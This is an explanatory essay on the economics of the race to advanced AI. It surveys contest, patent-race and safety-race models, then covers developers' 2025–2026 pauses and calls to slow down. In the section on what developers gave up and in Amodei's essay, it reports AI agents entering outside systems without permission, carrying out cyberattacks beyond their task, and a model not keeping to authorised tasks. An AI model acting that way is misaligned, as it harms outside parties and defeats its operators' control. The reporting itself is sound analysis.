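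But AI would also help imitators. A follower with good research agents could test a rumoured method in days. If it got those agents only weeks after the leader, the gap in ability would be larger, but the follower would not take longer to catch up. Seven weeks is also too short for most firms to connect a new model to their records and train their staff, so the leader would have trouble turning the larger gap into sales. It might gain more by using those weeks to secure chips or long contracts with customers.

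We could tell the two views apart by tracking the lag in months as developers automate more of their research. If Graylin is right, several rivals should keep matching each new level of ability in about the same number of months or fewer, and the leader's price should fall when they do. If research feedback protects a lead, the lag should grow longer for the developers that have automated most, and one company should stay ahead through several generations of models. Measuring the gap in index points would be misleading, because if everyone's research became ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from about 5 points to 47 without the lead lasting any longer.

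A fair test would also have to compare developers with similar amounts of compute. It would need the dates when developers first had their models internally, because a company that kept its best model private would look less far ahead than it was. The open-weight lag rose from three months to four, as it would if feedback were widening leads, but the Chinese developers' shortage of chips could just as easily have caused the rise.

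## How does the prize change the speed of development?

A bigger prize makes developers spend more on the race only if it widens the difference between coming first and coming second. A simple contest shows why. Suppose N equal firms compete to reach human-level AI. The winner earns V and each loser earns S, the runner-up prize. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend. (Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980.) If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend y, it can expect a profit of

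S + (V − S) × x/(x + y) − x.

The firm earns at least S before costs whatever happens, so it competes only for the difference, V − S. Another dollar of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², and the firm stops when the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

(V − S) × y/(x + y)² = 1.

Because the firms are equal, y = (N − 1)x and x + y = Nx. Each firm therefore spends (N − 1)(V − S)/N², and together they spend

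(N − 1)(V − S)/N.

With three firms, this gives:

| Winner earns (V) | Each loser earns (S) | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900bn | $0 | $600bn | $100bn |
| $900bn | $600bn | $200bn | $633bn |
| $1,500bn | $600bn | $600bn | $700bn |

In the last row, the three firms together earn $2.7 trillion before costs, three times as much as in the first row. They spend the same amount in both cases because the winner still earns $900 billion more than each loser. The $40 trillion value that Anthropic puts on knowledge work is therefore a poor guide to how much developers will hurry. The short leads of recent years suggest that the runner-up prize, S, is a large part of V for today's models. An investor who expects research feedback to turn a small lead into a permanent one will put S much lower.

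Total spending rises with more competitors, although each spends less. If V is $900 billion and S is zero, two firms spend $225 billion each and $450 billion in total, while ten spend $81 billion each and $810 billion in total.

Research may speed up by less than spending rises. If the pace of research rises with the square root of spending, tripling spending from $200 billion to $600 billion makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. The contest model assumes that firms can raise as much money as they want, but a developer that has already borrowed all it can will spend the same whether S is zero or somewhat higher.

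### Patent races

Economists first studied races like this for patents, which only the first inventor gets. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays once, at the start, for a research programme, and a bigger programme makes a discovery more likely in any given month. An extra rival makes each firm invest less, because its money is more likely to be wasted, but still brings the expected date of discovery forward.

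In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by having firms pay every month until somebody wins, instead of committing the full cost at the start. With that change, an extra rival makes each firm invest more. The rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the race, so the firm pays the higher monthly bill for less time. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they sign long contracts for some of their chips and rent others by the month. Patent theory therefore doesn't settle whether a new competitor makes the existing developers work faster.

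In later models, firms can watch each other's progress and respond, which can discourage the ones that fall behind, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close together. A short lag between developers may weaken the incentive to race by raising the runner-up prize, but it may also strengthen that incentive by keeping the race close, so that each firm's effort is more likely to decide the outcome.

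### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds safety to a model of the race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

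Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

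With a lead of 0.2 and enmity e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and if e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Enmity plays the same role here as V − S in the spending contest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to companies. A firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because the first-mover advantage is weak, or because a disaster would hurt an economy it depends on. A windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits, would give losers another reason to accept losing.

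Extra teams can make a disaster more likely because they narrow the gap between the best two. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the gap averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. With e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

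### Why firms might race for a prize they don't want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms in the market, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it, but all the firms keep racing.

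Suppose a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI safely, and every firm loses 300 in a disaster. With few firms and a 10% chance of disaster, the winner can expect 90 − 30 = 60. With more firms and less safety, the chance of disaster rises to 30%, and the winner can expect 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that stays out while others race can still expect to lose 90. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it can expect 35 − 90 = −55, so joining is better. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about by leaving the race.

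Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. It would help explain why executives warn about AI while investing heavily in it, and why they call for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm could raise each firm's expected profits.

Limiting developers' resources also has mixed effects in the model. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but when there are few firms, they may also make it safer because each firm can do more safety work. The result about the number of firms assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed, which is doubtful for AI. A new developer usually brings money from its own investors, so it may increase total safety spending as well as the speed of development.

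### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan treats the race as an investment option, meaning a right to invest now or later. An oil company with a drilling licence, for instance, can wait until it knows more about the field. Waiting is normally worth more when a mistake would be expensive, but Tan argues that this is not so when a mistake would hurt everyone equally.

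In the model, two players can deploy AGI at a cost of I. It is worth V in total if it is safe, which has probability q, and the follower gets a share s of that. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The leader and the follower can then expect

- leader: (1 − s)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- follower: sqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected damage, (1 − q)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above

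I ÷ ((1 − 2s)q),

but it is profitable only when V is above

(I + (1 − q)D) ÷ ((1 − s)q).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player $2 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth $125 billion, but leading loses money on average until AGI is worth $625 billion. A worse disaster widens the region. If the damage doubles to $4 trillion, the lower value stays at $125 billion and the upper one rises to $1,125 billion.

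However, the result depends heavily on the follower's share. If the follower gets 40%, the lower value rises from $125 billion to $625 billion. With an even split, leading is not better than following at any value of AGI.

Tan also considers players who each think they are more careful than the other. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, and failure would cause $2 trillion in damage, being first reduces the expected damage by 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. That alone covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. Greater potential damage gives a player with these beliefs more reason to hurry.

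The damage, D, cancels only because the model assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so waiting can't make anybody safer. If one player's delay led the other to delay too, both would have more time for safety research, and D would no longer cancel. Tan also leaves the value of waiting out of the two thresholds, so they compare payoffs on a single day. The players are meant to be countries in a race where the follower gets almost nothing, which doesn't describe companies selling models a few months apart.

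### When does danger slow the race?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology until they choose to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates danger, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A disaster would destroy all future profits, so a month with a 3% chance of disaster costs a firm 3% of what it expects to earn. The firm continues if another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 5%, but once that gain has fallen to 2%, it would prefer to stop if its rival won't overtake it.

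If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither has to worry that its rival will pull ahead after it stops. Suppose both have reached the point where further development isn't worth the risk, even if the rival has stopped. If one firm stops, the other has no reason to continue. The first can predict this, so it can stop safely, and neither goes past that point in any equilibrium (a situation where no firm gains by changing its own plan).

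This result can fail if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, because racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. When there is very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. In that case, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

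The disagreement with Tan is mostly about how a rival would respond. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. He replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own players are already racing. But developers in a race can still observe each other and change course, unless they are too close to deployment to have time.

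*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research progresses at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' maximum speed, and there is danger whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means moving only as fast as safety research.

The outcome depends on four rates. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, and λ is the risk of disaster while firms are ahead of it. If λ is constant, there are two cutoffs:

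| Risk | Possible outcome for two equally advanced firms |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They can't keep pacing |
| λ between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, but racing at all times is not an equilibrium |

Suppose a firm's own development adds 12% a month to its profit (α), its rival's development subtracts 8% (β), and a firm that slows down for safety research moves at half speed. If both firms slow down, each gives up 2% of profit growth a month, because it loses 6% from its own slowdown and regains 4% from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gives up 6%. If the risk is 4% a month, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to do so alone.

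If β rises to 11%, so that most of what a firm gains comes from its rival, the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 0.5%. Fierce competition for the same customers makes a joint slowdown cheaper, because the firms would mostly have been taking business from each other. Slowing down alone still costs 6%.

### Hidden progress

A developer can use a new model internally for months before rivals see it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace development gains a lead during the lag, and keeps that lead even if its rival finds out and starts racing.

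With the rates above and a discount rate of 6% a month, their formula gives a maximum lag of about three months if the risk is 2.5% a month, and about 14 months if it is 4%. If rivals' models stay hidden for longer than the maximum, a developer gains more by racing secretly than by keeping the agreement. Outside evaluators who track a developer's internal models could therefore make an agreement possible by shortening the lag, even if they had no power to stop anyone.

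*Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The results differ because of when the information is used. In the older model, a team uses it before its only decision, to work out how much safety to sacrifice. In the newer one, a firm can use it to punish a rival that has sped up, and the threat of punishment deters rivals from speeding up.

The main weakness of the newer model is its exponential profits. If both firms race and survive, their profits grow at α − β forever, so the discount rate has to be higher than that to keep total discounted profits finite. In the example, that means more than 4% a month, or about 60% a year, which is far higher than most investors would use. In the model, greater patience either favours pacing or makes no difference, so the direction of the results may still hold, but the lags in months shouldn't be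 taken literally.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a race shortens the takeoff period. As in Gan's study of compute for safety research, this period runs from programmer-level AI to AI better than any human expert. In the new model, each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. At the end, each surviving developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

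Three racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would make them take 69 months:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
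| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

In this model at least, developers also move much more slowly when a loser's payoff is closer to the winner's. In the main case, the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. If it got only twice as much, the race would take 29 months, and if it got ten times as much, just under 15 months.

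Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative danger before a developer accepts it. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, contest sensitivity κ (how strongly early arrival improves the odds) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, the minimum is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

For three developers with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, that is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is just r, or 0.25%. Racing triples r because each developer considers only the danger to itself, which is a third of the danger included under a common rule. The other 7.5% comes from the prize, which has no effect under a common rule because one of the developers wins it however slowly they all go.

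Gan traces the extra danger from racing to two causes, the reward for arriving early and developers' failure to count all of the danger their own research adds. The reward's share depends on which cause Gan removes first. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, to 75%. Removing the reward first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If each developer first has to count all of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward then eliminates only 39% of the original 69 points. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither percentage is the true share, and their average is 65%.

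### What happens if everyone publishes?

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all of its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would move everyone closer to the same danger. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would restore part of the head start. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings.

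Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three drops to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what a common rule achieves. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that a convincing commitment by one firm should lead the others to slow down. In Gan's model, when one developer slows slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with B, and speed up if it is smaller.

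More safety work wouldn't remove the incentive either. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, capability research would rise to 75% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under September's White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed.

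### How much depends on Gan's assumptions?

The 18 months, like the 75% chance of catastrophe, is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. Gan then chooses κ so that racing developers put exactly 50% of their compute into research. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the model can't be used to confirm that the race would take 18 months or that the prize drives it.

The prize accounts for 44% of the extra danger on average if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, compared with 65% if the chance is 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and developers' disregard for each other's losses are enough to push research above 50% without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%. The researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but the range includes values at which, by this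 calculation, the prize plays no role.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes developers choose 50%. In that case, if κ stays at 0.075, they race as fast as the model allows. If time brought no progress in safety, developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only add months with dangerous AI.

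The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that total compute keeps doubling every six months, which lets developers finish while using only 0.06% of it for capability research. After 69 months, total compute has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the racing developers used for research at the start. But developers pay for their chips with income and investors' money, and both could run out if they stopped releasing new models. The version with at most 12 months' delay depends much less on this assumption, so its 30-month figure is a more believable estimate of what a common rule might do.

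### Imitation, existing profits and liability

Cheap imitation slows a race because it narrows the difference between winning and losing. In the contest with a winner's prize (V) of $900 billion and a loser's prize (S) of zero, competing is worth $100 billion more to a firm than collecting the loser's prize without spending anything. Raising S to $600 billion cuts that gain to $33 billion. Copying also reduces what the winner earns. If V falls from $900 billion to $500 billion while S rises from zero to $200 billion, total spending falls from $600 billion to $200 billion, though someone must still build the original before others can copy it.

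Profits from existing models can slow a developer or speed it up. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces sales the monopolist already has. Consider again the developer whose next model would raise its income from $4 billion to $5.5 billion a month. Without rivals, it gains only $1.5 billion a month by finishing. But if a rival is about to release an equally good model that would cut the developer's income to $1 billion, finishing first is worth $4.5 billion a month. Current profits are therefore a reason to wait only while they are safe from competitors. They also give a developer more to lose in a disaster, which Gan's model leaves out because it doesn't count income from customers before the end of the takeoff. Long compute contracts can speed a developer up by making it more expensive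 to wait.

Liability slows a developer if the leader has to pay for damage and the follower doesn't. In Tan's model, the damage then no longer cancels out when a player compares leading with following. With the numbers used earlier, a liability of $100 billion for unsafe deployment raises the value at which a player wants to lead from $125 billion to $150 billion. To make the player wait as long as is best for both players together, the liability has to be $4 trillion, twice the damage to each of them. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money, but argues that a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

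The developer has to set the money aside before deployment, because a court can't collect from a bankrupt company or after a catastrophe that destroys everything. Tan proposes that a developer should forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In the formula, the developer loses the money only if the AI is unsafe, so the formula may understate how much this scheme would deter a developer without a certificate. The scheme would not deter a developer that had obtained a certificate too easily.

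### Which conclusions hold across the models?

The runner-up prize has the most dependable effect. It reduces spending in the simple contest, makes the winner safer in *Racing to the Precipice*, raises the value at which Tan's players deploy, and lengthens Gan's takeoff period. These models differ in almost every other way, so the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. But they measure different things and give no common estimate of a given prize's effect on development time in months.

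More competitors probably also increase the total danger, although the models differ on how much effort each competitor makes. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's give opposite answers because of a single difference in how firms pay for research. In Gan's model, each developer can also do less research when there are more developers, if each new one adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total.

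How rivals respond determines whether danger slows the race and whether transparency helps, and more mathematics won't show how they respond. The figures in months and percentages depend on assumed inputs, because nobody has used developers' behaviour to estimate the prize, the risk or the effect of a head start.

All these models also assume that firms agree on the danger or know it well enough to act on it. In the pacing example, two firms can't keep to a joint slowdown if the risk is below 2% a month. If one developer believes the risk is 4% and the other believes it is 1%, the second has no reason to slow down, even if it could rely on the first to do so. Real developers' estimates may well differ by more than that, and the disagreement could keep them racing even if the prize for being first were small.

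## What have developers done when speed and caution conflicted?

If the hope of being first drives developers as strongly as the five premises suggest, they can be expected to cut back on caution whenever it slows them down and a rival is close behind. In 2025 and 2026, they sometimes did this and sometimes did the opposite.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards on its models to their abilities. The company promised never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The promise had no exception for a race with competitors.

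Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully keeping an earlier safety promise. Its policy had numbered levels of safeguards, and the company had said it would define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Opus 4 came out with third-level protections but without everything Anthropic had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 wording was outdated and that its current policy did say which abilities would require the fourth level. It had still not published the detailed tests that would warn that a model was approaching that level. Finishing them first might have delayed the release, though Anthropic did apply the stricter protections that the model required.

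In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic must consider a pause only if it leads frontier AI development and there is a material risk of catastrophe.

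Under such a rule, a developer in second place would never have to stop, and the leader wouldn't have to stop for long. If the leader is three months ahead and stops completely, a rival will catch up in about three months, and the first condition will no longer hold. *Racing to the Precipice* makes a similar prediction, since the leader in its model can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

Anthropic takes the same position in its October 2026 prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the one exception is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if nobody else does. The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic's precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had just delayed a training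 run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### What developers gave up in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission during testing or training. Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table also includes two delays that Anthropic did not attribute to these incidents.

| Developer | What it gave up | For how long | What its rivals did |
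|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of Mythos | About four months | Google, OpenAI and Meta released new models |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September |
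| OpenAI, September | More training, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it has better safeguards | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic began holding back Mythos in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The effect on sales is harder to see. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although Mythos was off the market for most of it. The company already had more demand than it could serve, so another model might have added less revenue than it would for a developer with spare chips.

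OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. OpenAI said it also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. The September pause was broader, and the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its share listing while safety risks were mounting, so caution may have delayed its access to public investors' money.

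Anthropic's pause of its training environments was also a response to incidents. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an error in tests run with an outside partner had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. The later training delay is a better test of the incentive argument because, by Amodei's account, no incident forced it. In an essay on November 30, he wrote that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which the model learns from text) from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

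On Epoch's index, the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a typical lead. But starting training six weeks late may not delay the finished model by as much. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and their results might shorten the later stages. The company says it will wait beyond January if its safeguards are still not good enough.

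The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making models behave as intended), security and related work, and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These transfers could mean more lost capability research than the six weeks, since a researcher who works on security for a year does none in that time. Amodei describes all of Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and doesn't promise to make them permanent.

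Tech Trenches is sceptical about the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, it released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which investors read as a risk and the essay then presented as leadership. These are good reasons not to treat the delay as proof of restraint. But the delay probably did happen, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in a prospectus would expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

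### Could the pauses have been good business?

The pauses show that developers sometimes give up time for safety, contrary to the simplest version of the incentive argument. They are still consistent with a version in which developers pause when it protects their income.

Anthropic's prospectus gave theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property as the reason for the training delay, and the essay a month later added alignment. Preventing theft serves safety, but it also protects the developer's lead, because a thief could run the model without paying to train it. If a developer expects a four-month lead worth $3 billion a month, a six-week delay reduces the lead's value from $12 billion to $7.5 billion. If theft would end the lead at once, a delay that eliminated the risk of theft would pay for itself only if that risk had been above 37.5%. That is a high threshold, so theft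 alone probably wouldn't justify the delay unless it shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, or better security also protects several later models.

There was also a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that gives an agent access to its records wants to know the agent will keep to its task. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times that investors' more immediate concern is what "model misbehavior" means for "whether or not they can scale". OpenAI gave up sales in October, but releasing the model might have lost it customers later.

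New models matter a great deal to sales. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. Many customers would have kept paying for an older model if its replacement had been late, so a delay would have cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue. Even so, the figure makes a voluntary delay more surprising if a developer cares only about income.

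Anthropic has been slower to give up some of its current income. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Some delay is unavoidable, because a company can't fairly cut off every customer it suspects, but faster enforcement would be a form of caution that immediately reduced Anthropic's revenue.

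Investors can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. Its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes after the listing, so they can accept a delay that other shareholders dislike. But they are large shareholders themselves and still need investors' money to pay for compute.

### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress across the industry. He gave two reasons for his change of position. AI was starting to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

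1. Every frontier developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

A developer can take only the first step on its own. The second may need governments because, as Amodei acknowledged, some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

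Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

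At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The accord may make each model safer without changing what a developer gains by reaching human-level AI first.

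A developer gives up very little by supporting a joint slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. Tech Trenches had described Anthropic's earlier conditional pledge as one "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. This is a fair criticism if the pledge is treated as evidence of motive, though a sincere developer might make the same pledge if, as in Gan's model, slowing alone achieves little. Giving the evaluators access is better evidence of motive, because the developer gives up some secrecy whether or not anyone slows down, and the access would let rivals check whether an agreement was being kept.

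### Other reasons to hurry

Rivalry between states is another explanation for developers' haste, besides income, and Amodei relies on it when he rejects a complete halt to AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing in November that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely.

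Some executives may also believe that their own company would be the safest winner. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. He argues that a developer could set the same example from second place. If he is right, the race to the top is a better reason for Anthropic to be near the frontier than to be first.

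Scientific ambition is harder to measure, but OpenAI set out to build AGI when Altman still had no idea how the company would make money. Ambition may have mattered more then than it does now, since developers could not spend as much as they do today without customers and investors.

These motives should lead to different behaviour when conditions change. A developer that mainly wants income should slow down if coming second becomes nearly as profitable as coming first. One that fears China should respond mainly to whether Chinese developers slow down too. One that believes itself to be the safest should feel less need to be first as it comes to trust its rivals' precautions. In practice, the motives are difficult to tell apart. Amodei, for example, wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would suit both a developer worried about authoritarian governments and one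 that wanted protection from cheap competitors.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that even the likely winner would do better not to race. They mainly oppose people who want the United States to build AGI before China, but their argument also covers companies. They count an actor as racing only if its main motive is to reach AGI faster than others.

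People who argue for racing usually assume that AGI is possible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to take control over everyone else), that it matters greatly who gets this advantage, and that somebody else is racing. They add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it sooner. They also argue that slowing down would add little safety, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them.

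On these assumptions, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The middle column below gives the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing. The last column is an invented example in which racing is also dangerous, which lowers each side's payoff by 2 if one of them races and by 3 if both do.

| What the two sides do | Case for racing | With danger included |
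|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the other side does. With danger included, each side should do what it expects the other to do. If the other holds back, holding back is better than racing (3 versus 2), and if the other races, racing is better than holding back (−1 versus −2). The outcome then depends on what each side expects of the other, so trying to change those expectations can be worthwhile.

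Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the danger of racing is large because several disasters could happen independently. For instance, AI could escape human control, the winner could misuse it, or a country that feared permanent domination by a rival might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that the winner would gain complete domination. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that cooperation and deterrence can influence what an opponent does.

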